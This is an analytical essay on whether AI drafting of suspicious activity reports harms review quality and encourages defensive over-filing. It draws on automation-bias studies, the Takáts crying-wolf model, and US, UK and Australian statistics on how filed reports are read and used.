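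Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used crowd workers with no stake in the task, and the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real jobs. This is a good reason to discount the crowd-work studies, but it applies less to the study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians did a simulated version of their own work.

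Clinicians also seem to recognise many poor drafts in practice. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), clinicians used 132 of 1,570 drafted replies. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Some omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were more common in the used drafts, but the largest increase, 1.1 percentage points, amounts to one or two drafts. The overall difference is better evidence, though it shows clinicians rejecting bad drafts, which an analyst who has to file something may not be able to do.

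*For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, cites a still better result, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words probably look wrong, which makes them easier to catch than a plausible but false sentence about wire transfers. According to the paper, omissions are especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what isn't there.

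AI reviewers also have trouble noticing what is missing. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would matter to a busy compliance team. An AI reviewer would probably catch a wrong deposit total that a tired analyst missed, but both could easily overlook an import contract that nobody put in the file.

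There are no comparable figures for banks' drafting systems. The evaluations of Co-Investigator AI and OCBC's pipeline did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that OCBC's texts may influence analysts' judgement, and that plausible sentences occasionally misrepresent the evidence subtly. The bank relies on restrictive instructions to the model and periodic human review to limit both problems.

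### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can make a reviewer more careful or too trusting. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

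The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

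Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a brief answer. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanations in cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, but this comparison left out cases where the advice could have made more difference.

The table shows how often radiologists followed the AI's diagnosis (for the list of five, its top suggestion).

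| What they saw | Diagnosis and explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with detailed reasoning as without it. They did much worse with the list of five. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options discourages people from thinking of others, and a SAR draft with a neat list of red flags might likewise discourage reviewers from thinking of innocent explanations. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only a handful of cases, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

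The middle column is the most worrying for SARs. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed a correct diagnosis 94% of the time even though the explanation was wrong. That does the patient little harm because the diagnosis is what matters, but in a SAR the investigator receives the explanation. An analyst who already agrees that the shop owner should be reported could likewise approve a report that gives a wrong reason.

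The radiologists also had an advantage that many reviewers lack: the scan was in front of them, so they could compare each step with it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a simple model of why this matters. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability *q*, and a reviewer who looks for an error that is there needs κ minutes on average to find it. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes of work later. The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs more than it is likely to save, which happens when

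q × e^(−V/κ) = κ / (c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with an error. The right side doesn't contain *q*, so better drafting software lets a sensible reviewer finish sooner but doesn't reduce that share. This holds until the drafts are so good that checking stops being worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce the share.

The next table applies the formula to invented SAR drafts, of which 20% contain an error that takes ten minutes to fix.

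| Average time to find an error | Cost of a missed error | Best checking time | Drafts filed with an error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 600 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2.5 minutes | 600 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.42% |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 10% |
| 2.5 minutes | 60 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 5% |

Linking each sentence to the matching transactions could plausibly move a bank from the first row of the table to the second, with less work and fewer errors. But a bank will decide how much to check based on the consequences it expects to face itself. It doesn't bear the loss when an agent spends a week on a false lead, and if readers seldom check its reports, it will seldom hear about its mistakes. Such a bank is in the lower half of the table, where one draft in ten or twenty is filed with errors even though the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased.

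Links don't help a reviewer find an unfaithful reason. No amount of reading will reveal one, so in this model the best amount of time to spend looking is zero.

The model also assumes that reviewers know how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo tested what happens when they don't, using an AI reviewer that checked short briefs against company filings. When told that the drafts erred a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Lijo hasn't tested this on people. Learning the true rate also takes work. A bank would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

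### Writing as a check on judgement

Everything above concerns a reviewer looking for faults in a finished text. Some of the damage may happen earlier, when the analyst stops writing.

An analyst who has to explain in writing why the wires are suspicious might check the loan file. Someone editing an AI draft starts with an explanation already written, and can ask whether it is true but is less likely to ask what else would explain the wires. On this view, automating the narrative removes a check on the bank's decision, whether or not anyone reads the report.

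This is plausible, but there doesn't seem to be an experiment that tests whether professionals decide better when they write a justification or when they edit one. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. A bank could put the import contract in the loan file of a practice case, have half its analysts write the narrative and the other half edit a draft, and count how many in each group find the contract.

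The indirect evidence is mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which people judging branching lists of possible causes were less likely to notice omissions when the list was longer. This favours writing from a blank page, where there is no such list. But peer reviewers of scientific papers also write out their reasons, and they can still miss flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

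Writing can also make the writer more committed to a conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues mention studies in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians considerably before they had formed a hypothesis, but very little afterwards. An analyst who has spent an hour arguing that the shop owner is laundering money may likewise be slow to accept the import contract.

Much of the work of writing a SAR doesn't involve reasoning. Copying dates and account numbers into prose probably doesn't improve anyone's judgement, and software can do it with fewer mistakes. If writing improves judgement at all, it most likely does so in the few sentences that explain why the activity is suspicious. Those are also the sentences where a fluent draft is most tempting to accept.

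### Whether drafting tools free time for investigation

Supporters of drafting tools can argue that analysts who spend less time typing have more time to investigate and are more likely to open the loan file. This requires that the tool still save time once review is counted, and that the bank use that time for investigation.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. It found inconsistent savings in measured time, although many clinicians felt less burdened. This is a reason for caution about Co-Investigator AI's time savings, which come from investigators' ratings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in research at NYU, and notes that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset it.

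Drafts that nobody needs also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. A bank that generates a page of reasons for every dismissed alert could also give its staff unnecessary text to read.

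SAR narratives are longer than messages to patients, so AI drafting could save more time. But the measured speedup on long professional tasks still depends heavily on whether it counts the time spent on review and repair. When OpenAI announced GDPval, a test of AI on professional work, it described models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that the GDPval paper gives GPT-5 a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Newer models should need less repair, but even if no draft had needed any, review time alone would have limited GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times.

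A large time saving can also be a sign that people have stopped checking. Lijo describes a study in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

There is even less evidence on what banks do with the time they save. FNBO reports that AI agents halve the research time for an alert, but a bank could use that time to investigate each customer more thoroughly, clear more alerts or employ fewer analysts, and the reported saving doesn't show which. FNBO's tools also save time on the research itself, which is the work analysts were supposed to do with the extra time, so an analyst who now has time to open the loan file may also have more reason to assume that the agent already did.

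## Why institutions file more reports than they need to

A bank that uses the time AI saves to clear more alerts will probably also file more reports. How useful the extra reports are depends partly on why the bank files them, and banks often file because they fear a penalty.

### The filing threshold

Suppose an analyst has gone through the furniture-repair shop's account and still can't tell whether the owner is laundering money. If the bank cares only about its own costs, it will file a report when

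p × F > c

*p* is the chance that the activity is criminal, *c* is what a report costs the bank, and *F* is the bank's expected penalty if the activity is criminal and the bank files nothing. *F* is much smaller than the fines in the news, because the bank is fined only if the authorities discover the crime and notice that the bank missed it. If the fine is $5 million and the chance of being caught is 1%, *F* is $50,000.

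With that *F*, a bank that spends $500 on a report will file whenever the chance of crime is above 1%. If AI cuts the cost to $50, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The effect on volume depends on how many alerts lie between the two thresholds. Say the bank has 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are above 1% and another 500 are between 0.1% and 1%. It would go from 100 reports to 600, and the 500 new ones would contain fewer than five crimes on average. (All these figures are invented.)

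The formula has no term for the reader, because the bank doesn't bear the burden of false leads. Simons (2025), in *SARs Report for 2024*, cites Jim Richards, a former head of financial-crime risk management at Wells Fargo. Richards says he has never heard of an institution being punished for filing too many SARs, and that regulators' sanctions over SARs have always been for missing or late ones. *Defensive filing* means filing mainly to avoid such a penalty, which is rational under these rules.

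The formula is a simplification, because regulators usually fine a bank for a failing compliance programme, not for one missed customer. Compliance officers therefore have to guess *F* for a particular report, and they have good reason to guess high.

### Crying wolf

*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) turned this problem into the first formal economic model of money-laundering enforcement. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a high or low signal of suspicion. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank filed one and decides how hard to investigate. If it prosecutes laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

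Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90% of the time. The signal is high for 90 of the laundering transactions and for 90 of the 900 honest ones. The government investigates a transaction harder when it is more likely to be laundering. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume investigation costs are such that the government's chance of uncovering the truth about a transaction equals the chance that the transaction is laundering.

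| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports | 180 | 1,000 |
| Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | 50% | 10% |
| Transactions the government gets to the bottom of | 100 | 100 |
| Launderers it prosecutes | 45 | 10 |

The government investigates the same number of transactions either way, but if the bank reports everything, the reports no longer help the government choose which ones. It would then catch ten launderers, the same number as if the bank reported nothing.

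Suppose the fine for a missed launderer is $1 million. If the bank doesn't report a low-signal transaction, there is a 1.2% chance that it is laundering and, if so, a 1.2% chance that the government finds out. The expected fine is therefore about $150. A bank will stay silent if a report costs $500, but it will report every transaction if a report costs only $50. The reports then become worthless because they no longer separate suspicious transactions from the rest.

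Takáts's main remedy is a moderate fine, high enough that the bank monitors transactions and low enough that it doesn't report everything. If monitoring costs $100 per transaction and reports cost $500, the right fine in this example is between about $173,000 and $3.4 million. If reports cost $50, the range shrinks to between $99,000 and $336,000, and a regulator could easily set a fine outside it.

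If reporting is very cheap compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everything. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $450 fee would bring the cost of a report back to $500. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make banks think before filing. Takáts also suggests a period free of fines for banks that report well. In 2006, Takáts warned that new technology would probably lower reporting costs and could lead banks to cry wolf.

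In the model, fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the harm is greater, so it is more likely to catch a bank that fails to report, and a smaller fine is enough to make banks report. On this view, the higher fines that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001 were an understandable mistake.

Takáts's weakest assumption for our purposes is that a report gives the government only a yes or no. A real SAR includes a narrative, and a good narrative would let the reader distinguish a 50% case from a 1% case, so the extra reports would do much less harm. Takáts assumes a short report can't convey what the bank knows. AI drafting could make that assumption more accurate if software describes weak cases as fluently, and with as many red flags, as strong ones.

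### Evidence for crying wolf

Takáts tested the model on American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and other depository institutions grew on average by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that institutions were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

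This fits the theory, but the series is short and many other things changed during it. For example, prosecutors may have had different priorities after 2001. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers the policy ideas as suggestions for debate.

Better evidence comes from Italy, and it is more favorable to regulators. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian FIU to compare changes in reporting after on-site inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

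This result can be consistent with Takáts's model, in which stronger penalties improve the information the government gets until they become excessive, and then make it worse. The Italian banks may have been at a point where more pressure still helped. The result does mean that a rise in filings after a regulator gets tougher isn't proof of defensive filing.

American penalties have grown well beyond the ones Takáts studied. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, the agency imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in three cases that year. Most filers will never receive such a fine, but these penalties probably raise the *F* they expect.

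### What the counts show so far

If cheap drafting has already set off a flood of reports, it should be visible in the totals.

| Series | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, official total, year to September | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| US, public database, calendar year | | 3,809,823 | 3,801,691 | over 4.105 million |
| UK, year to March | | | 872,048 | 866,616 |

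The two American series differ mainly in what they count. Richards says in the article by Simons that the public database counts only original reports. Amended and corrected reports, and those that continue an earlier one, add an estimated 20% to 22%. Adding these gives about 4.6 million for 2024, close to the official 4.7 million, which also covers a different twelve months. FinCEN's notes on the database, *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020), don't mention continuing reports, but they give smaller reasons for discrepancies, such as the exclusion of blank fields.

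The official total rose by about 12% in three years, more slowly than before. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) counts 2.75 million SARs in 2019, including continuing ones, so filings grew by more than half between then and fiscal 2022. Language models writing narratives didn't drive that growth, because fiscal 2022 ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

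Some of the increase came from crime. Simons gives about 350,000 check-fraud SARs for 2021 and 683,000 for 2022, as gangs stole checks from the mail and altered them. That rise is larger than the growth in the official total of SARs in any year since. AI drafting would need to have a large effect on filings to be noticeable among changes of this size.

The newest American figure is slightly more suggestive of an effect from AI drafting. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* reports that calendar-year filings grew by 8%, after no growth the year before. The official total, which stops in September, grew by only about 2%. Filings may have picked up in the last months of 2025, but a single quarter is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Reports of cyber-related crime also rose by 30%, so AI drafting is only one of several possible causes of the growth.

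The British total was flat, but there was a similar increase within the year. Monthly figures in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* add up to about 411,000 reports from April to September 2024 and 456,000 in the following six months, an increase of 11%. More than half of the increase came from electronic-money and payment firms, whose reports rose by 43%. AI could be a cause, since fintech companies tend to adopt it early, but they also tend to gain customers quickly. Half a year of data isn't enough to separate these explanations or rule out a seasonal pattern.

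Small countries can see much larger jumps, and a few firms can produce them. Reports in the Bahamas rose by 50% in 2025, according to The Tribune's *FIU sees 50% surge in suspicious transactions* (2026). The FIU there attributed the rise to more reporting and vigilance by financial institutions.

The same could happen in the United States, where filing is concentrated. According to FinCEN's 2020 notice, ten of the 12,148 institutions that filed in 2019 accounted for nearly half of all SARs, while more than half of the institutions filed fewer than ten each. If a few large compliance departments lowered their thresholds for filing, the national total would rise sharply. The lack of an AI-driven surge so far is therefore only modest evidence that none is coming.

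### Reporting the same customer every 90 days

Some of the volume comes from customers whom the bank has already reported. When suspicious activity continues after a first SAR, the bank files a *continuing* report, traditionally after every 90-day review period until the activity stops. Continuing reports made up about 15% of filings in 2019, or roughly 400,000.

Banks have a strong incentive to file a continuing report. It takes little work, because most of the narrative already exists. Not filing is also riskier than it was the first time, since the bank is now on record as suspecting the customer. An opinion article in American Banker, *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, calls the repeated SAR a "regulatory shield" that let banks show they knew about a risk while keeping the customer.

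If the bank files four reports a year on the shop owner, each with new dates and the same sentence about the wires, the later reports could help an agent who wants to know whether the deposits have continued. But if nobody at the bank reconsiders why the owner sends the money, the narrative has become a form letter, which software can write at almost no cost. FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified their expectations for these reviews in October 2025, so continuing reports may become less common. That decline could hide a rise in original reports in the official total, but not in the public database if Richards is right about what it counts.

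### Too many reports and too few

The most direct warning about AI came from AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU and anti-money-laundering regulator. In December 2025, its officials met several banks to urge more careful use of AI in their reports, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Industry sources said AUSTRAC had privately reprimanded one major bank. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency didn't want a flood of low-quality reports full of data but with little intelligence value, and that banks might be filing large numbers to avoid penalties.

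The warning is weaker evidence that a flood of reports already exists than the headline suggests. Miller also said that banks were leaning towards fewer, better reports, and that AUSTRAC would need to assess the matter if banks wanted to use AI "just to increase the volume". The account of the reprimand comes from unnamed sources.

AUSTRAC has the same concern about volume, though its documents don't attribute the volume to AI. *Cost to small business* (2026), an AUSTRAC briefing for parliamentary hearings in February, lists proposals for cutting red tape that include reducing the number of reports "that contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes" and improving the way firms submit reports in large volumes. AUSTRAC receives over 450,000 suspicious matter reports a year and expects more, because many new kinds of business came under its rules in July 2026.

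Yet AUSTRAC has also spent much of its time asking for more reports. It found that 98% of wealth management businesses filed nothing in 2025, and that three firms filed nearly two-thirds of the sector's reports. In an earlier compliance survey, 92% of these businesses claimed they had no high-risk customers. AUSTRAC has raised similar concerns about the 50 branches of foreign banks in Australia, which moved A$2.5 trillion in and out of the country in a year. Its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said of the branches that "low reporting doesn't mean low risk," IT Brief Australia reported.

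Takáts's model can explain both problems. A business has nothing to report unless it monitors its customers, and monitoring costs money whether or not it finds anything. A small financial adviser that thinks the chance of a fine is close to zero won't monitor them. A major bank has already paid for monitoring and has seen other banks fined enormous sums, so it files a report whenever it is in doubt.

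This also explains why AUSTRAC's campaigns seem to work. Thomas told an industry conference that reporting had gone up after a campaign aimed at non-bank lenders. A letter from the regulator raises the penalty a firm expects, and the first reports from a firm that has never looked are likely to include some obvious cases. The same reasoning shows a drawback of Takáts's reporting fee. The fee might restrain the major bank, but it would give the adviser another reason not to look, unless the regulator exempted small filers.

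### Which cost limits the volume

AI can make three parts of the process cheaper: raising alerts, investigating them and writing the reports. They have different effects on volume.

Many SARs already took little effort to write, although writing is the part that vendors of drafting tools emphasise. FinCEN's 2020 notice shows that institutions submitted about 85% of their 2019 reports in batches, a method that mostly large filers with automated systems use. About 44% of narratives were no longer than half a page. Even long narratives often took little thought. In a sample from two of the largest filers outside banking, 94% of the longer narratives were long because they listed transactions that the firm seemed to have tracked automatically. A language model saves such a firm very little time. It saves much more on a complicated bank case with several suspects, where an analyst might otherwise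 write for hours.

The price of a report also matters only in comparison with the alternative. By the time an analyst decides whether to file, the bank has already paid for the investigation, and if it decides against filing, it may still write a closure rationale. Call the cost of that note *d*. The bank then files when

p × F > c − d

If a report costs $500, a closure rationale costs $200 and *F* is still $50,000, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.6%. So requiring banks to explain why they didn't file also pushes them to file. If AI writes both documents for almost nothing, the difference in cost disappears, and the bank might as well report everyone it has investigated, at least as far as paperwork costs are concerned.

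But a bank can't report people it hasn't investigated, and for most banks this limits the volume. OCBC's analysts, for instance, can get through only about 100 cases a week. If software wrote the narratives, that number would rise only slightly, because analysts would save only the time they spend typing. Software that investigates ten times as fast could raise it to 1,000. Agents that investigate, like those at FNBO and OnePay, are more likely to cause a surge in reports than tools that only draft.

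They could also prevent one. In the earlier example, each report cost the bank $50 and its signal was wrong one time in ten. The expected fine for staying silent about a low-signal transaction was $149, so the bank filed on everyone. If better investigation makes the signal right 95% of the time, that fine drops to about $34, which is less than the cost of a report, and the bank can stay silent about those transactions. An agent that opens the shop owner's loan file and finds the import contract might save the FIU a report. If it only checks the usual sources faster, it will probably produce more reports.

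Cheaper alerts matter most at firms that don't monitor their customers at all, and least at a bank like OCBC, which already has far more alerts than its analysts can handle. If inexpensive software led Australia's wealth managers to start monitoring their customers, they would file more reports, and AUSTRAC would presumably welcome the increase.

Once software both investigates cases and writes the reports, the remaining limit is how fast a person can approve them. In an eight-hour day, an analyst can approve twelve reports at forty minutes each, or 720 at forty seconds each.

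## How many filed reports are opened, read and acted on

If software lets analysts approve hundreds of reports a day, it matters how many the authorities can use. Published figures on their use range from under 3% to over 90%. Most are compatible because they measure different things. Some count records found by a search, some count reports a person read, and others count investigations in which a report appeared at some point.

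### Retrieved

The best data on how often filed reports are accessed are for currency transaction reports (CTRs). US institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 through 2023. GAO analysed access data from FinCEN's search portal and found that law enforcement agencies had accessed about 9 million of them, or 5.4%.

That average is a little low because the newest reports have had less time to match a search. Agencies accessed 5.7% of CTRs within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine, although these figures cover different filing years. Agencies accessed less than 1% of CTRs more than twice.

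Some agencies also download the reports into their own systems, so the portal's data doesn't capture all access. For fiscal 2023, GAO combined that data with access records from those systems. That year, agencies accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the CTRs filed since 2014, or less than 3%. GAO has no ten-year figure that covers both routes. It would be higher than the portal's 5.4%, but how much higher is unknown.

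A recorded access doesn't necessarily mean that someone read the report. The internal system at IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax agency's detective branch, records an access whenever a user loads a page that includes the report among other material. Portal users can download 5,000 reports at once. The data also miss some use, because the portal's results screen shows some of a report's contents without recording an access. But officials at two agencies that use CTRs heavily told GAO that investigators would normally open a relevant report.

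This evidence covers reports that have no narrative, so it can't show how often anyone reads a bank's reasons for suspicion. There is no public equivalent for SARs. The closest figures are for structuring, the offence in our furniture-repair example. From 2019 through 2022, institutions reported over 900,000 instances of structuring a year, and agencies accessed structuring SARs through the portal more than 450,000 times a year.

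Agencies probably open SARs much more often than CTRs, given how large the gap is between this ratio and the 5.4%. That would make sense, since the filer of a SAR is at least alleging something. But the ratio doesn't mean that agencies open half of these SARs, because a report opened five times counts as five accesses, many of the accesses may be to older reports, and the figures leave out agencies' internal systems.

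FinCEN prefers to count searches. Authorised users ran 63.9 million in fiscal 2025, about 13 for every SAR filed that year. But a search can return sixty reports or none, and most of the agencies GAO interviewed search every type of Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) report at once. About 96% of the searches took place in agencies' own systems, where FinCEN doesn't track what happens next.

IRS-CI alone ran 3.9 million searches. Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that IRS-CI opened about 2,600 investigations that year. That would be 1,500 searches for each new investigation. Agents probably didn't enter most of these searches by hand, so software may have run long lists of names against the database.

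### Read

FinCEN doesn't publish how many SARs are read, but the cases that agencies nominate for its annual awards give some indication. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions in which investigators had reviewed 16,172 BSA reports, or about 437 per case. This shows that investigators do read many reports when building a large case. But agencies nominate cases because the reports were useful, so a typical investigation probably involves far fewer.

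Britain publishes better figures. Staff at the UK's FIU (the UKFIU), part of the National Crime Agency, select certain SARs to read each day and send the important ones straight to the police or another agency. The UKFIU's *Suspicious Activity Reports Annual Report 2022* (2022) gives totals for three categories over the two years to March 2022.

| Category | Read and triaged | Passed on | Share passed on |
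| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable people at immediate risk of exploitation | 117,887 | 37,524 | 32% |
| Politically exposed people, such as ministers | 51,087 | 3,747 | 7% |
| Integrity: suspicion of police or civil service staff | 66,333 | 1,601 | 2% |

The unit received 1.64 million SARs in those two years, so it read about 14% of them for these purposes, or less if some reports belong to two categories. Its separate cryptocurrency team had reviewed 65,505 reports since September 2021.

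The cryptocurrency team found its reports partly by searching for keywords. Better keywords and more contact with other organisations helped raise the number it identified from about 80 a day to 350. Whether anyone reads a narrative can therefore depend on its wording. The team could miss an important report if a drafting tool left out the usual term, and its queue would fill with unimportant ones if the tool added such terms to every draft.

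The UKFIU passes on reports about vulnerable people most often, probably because the police can still prevent harm. In one case, a firm worried that a rogue trader was charging a customer far too much for building work. The customer had already paid over £80,000. The unit passed the report to the police, who arrested the trader and some associates at the customer's house. The payments alone would have looked like an expensive renovation, so the firm's explanation of its suspicion seems to have led to the arrests.

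The 2023–24 figures in the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* cover only the integrity and politically exposed categories. Staff read 60,671 reports in one category and 47,005 in the other. Of these, they passed on between 2,200 and 2,300, or about 2%.

These low percentages are easy to misuse. In *UK banks file 85% of annual SARs*, Clarke notes that the unit read 58,055 integrity-related SARs in 2024–25 and passed on 533. Clarke, who runs a company that sells investigation software, takes this as a sign that many SARs lack useful intelligence and are probably defensive filings. But these reports were selected for a possible link to a corrupt police officer or civil servant. A search for something rare and serious would be expected to have a low yield, and we can infer very little from it about the other 800,000 reports.

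Police can also search SARs themselves, without waiting for the UKFIU to send them. By 2022, 2,919 people had registered for Arena, the software that trained officers used for these searches. The National Crime Agency's annual report doesn't include the number of SARs officers open this way, so the British figures are a minimum, and the share of SARs that somebody reads could be much higher than 14%.

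A small FIU has a much easier job. Jersey's received 2,160 SARs in 2025, according to Comsure's *Key Takeaways from FIU Jersey's 2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is about nine per working day, which a handful of people could read with care. The FIU sent out nearly 1,900 intelligence reports, 780 of them abroad. One intelligence report may draw on several SARs, so these figures don't show what share of the SARs it passed on.

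### Reports that ask a question

In some British SARs, a firm that suspects it is about to handle the proceeds of crime asks the UKFIU for a *defence against money laundering* (DAML), which protects the firm from prosecution if it goes ahead. The UKFIU has seven working days to refuse. If the firm hears nothing in that time, it may treat the request as granted.

Suppose the furniture shop were in Leeds and its bank asked for a DAML before sending the next wire abroad. Someone at the agency would then read the narrative against a deadline, and the false sentence about the wires could matter within days. If the agency refused, the payment would stop for up to 31 days while the police investigated, and extensions could take that to 186 days. The owner might miss a payment on a genuine import contract because an analyst hadn't opened the loan file.

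In 2023–24, the National Crime Agency received 57,081 DAML requests, about one for every 15 SARs. It expressly granted 18%, refused 5% and gave neither answer to the other 77%. Some of those may have been incomplete, and the agency may have let the seven days run out on others. So even here, we can't be sure that somebody considered each argument, although the agency reports an average decision time of 3.11 days across all requests.

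The refusals are some of the best evidence that reports change decisions. The agency refused 2,881 requests, of which 1,797 led directly to action against the money, mostly orders freezing bank accounts. It later granted 906 others. In 1,804 of the refused cases, the agency knew of no existing investigation, and 976 of those led the authorities to freeze or seize a total of £121 million. Without the reports, the authorities probably would not have acted in those 976 cases, or at least not then.

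A refusal isn't always a success, though. Clifford Chance's *NCA Annual Report Highlights Key SAR and DAML Trends for 2023-2024* (2025) points out that the NCA doesn't clearly define "refusal". The firm assumes it also covers requests refused because they contained too little information.

Refusals rose by 44% that year even though requests fell by 23%. The threshold at which banks must ask before operating an account had been £250, and the government had raised it to £1,000, which removed many small requests. This fits Takáts's argument that fewer reports can be more informative. But the agency also credits better-written requests and better selection of cases by its own staff, and these figures aren't enough to separate the three explanations.

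The next year, the number of requests barely changed, but the authorities denied suspects a record £382.6 million, up 59%. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) concludes that the quality of SARs matters more than their quantity. That may be true, but The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* reports that a single request accounted for over £103 million. Without it, the increase would have been about 16%. A new levy had also paid for nearly 400 more investigators, analysts and other staff across British law enforcement, so the same narratives could have produced more results.

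Decisions also got faster. The average fell to 2.8 days, according to AAT Comment's *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) annual report* (2026).

### Acted on

American figures on results come mainly from IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI). FinCEN reports that 11.7% of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 originated from a Bank Secrecy Act filing. In 88.6% of them, the main subject had at least one such filing, but that figure doesn't show whether the filing contributed to the investigation.

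The 11.7% is reasonably good evidence of action, since an agent or analyst presumably opened an investigation because of a report. The 88.6% only means that a report existed. Agents may have built the case around it, or found it later and learned nothing. Institutions file over 21 million CTRs a year, so anyone who runs a cash business is likely to be in the database, whether or not they cheat on their taxes. The 88.6% would be more informative if we knew how many similar people who were not under investigation also had filings, but FinCEN's review doesn't include that number.

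The FBI's figures also measure links between BSA reports and cases. Reports were linked to 47.6% of active investigations in its organised-crime drug programme, 38.8% in complex financial crime and 15.1% in international terrorism. The FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" such reports in the year. FinCEN doesn't say how many of these cases started with a report, or how many would have gone differently without one.

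Across the five programmes in the FBI's table, subjects of FBI investigations appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025. If those were all filed that year, they make up 0.4% of the year's SARs. The share of SARs relevant to some investigation must be higher, because other FBI programmes and hundreds of other agencies also use the database. But most of the people banks report are clearly not under investigation by these parts of the FBI.

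British analysts have tried to measure SARs' contribution more directly. When police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland record in a shared database that they have seized or frozen criminal assets, they can tick a box to say that a SAR assisted. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025) progress report counts these ticks. SARs assisted in freezing or seizing £230.4 million in the year to March 2023, or 36% of the total, and in at least 73 convictions.

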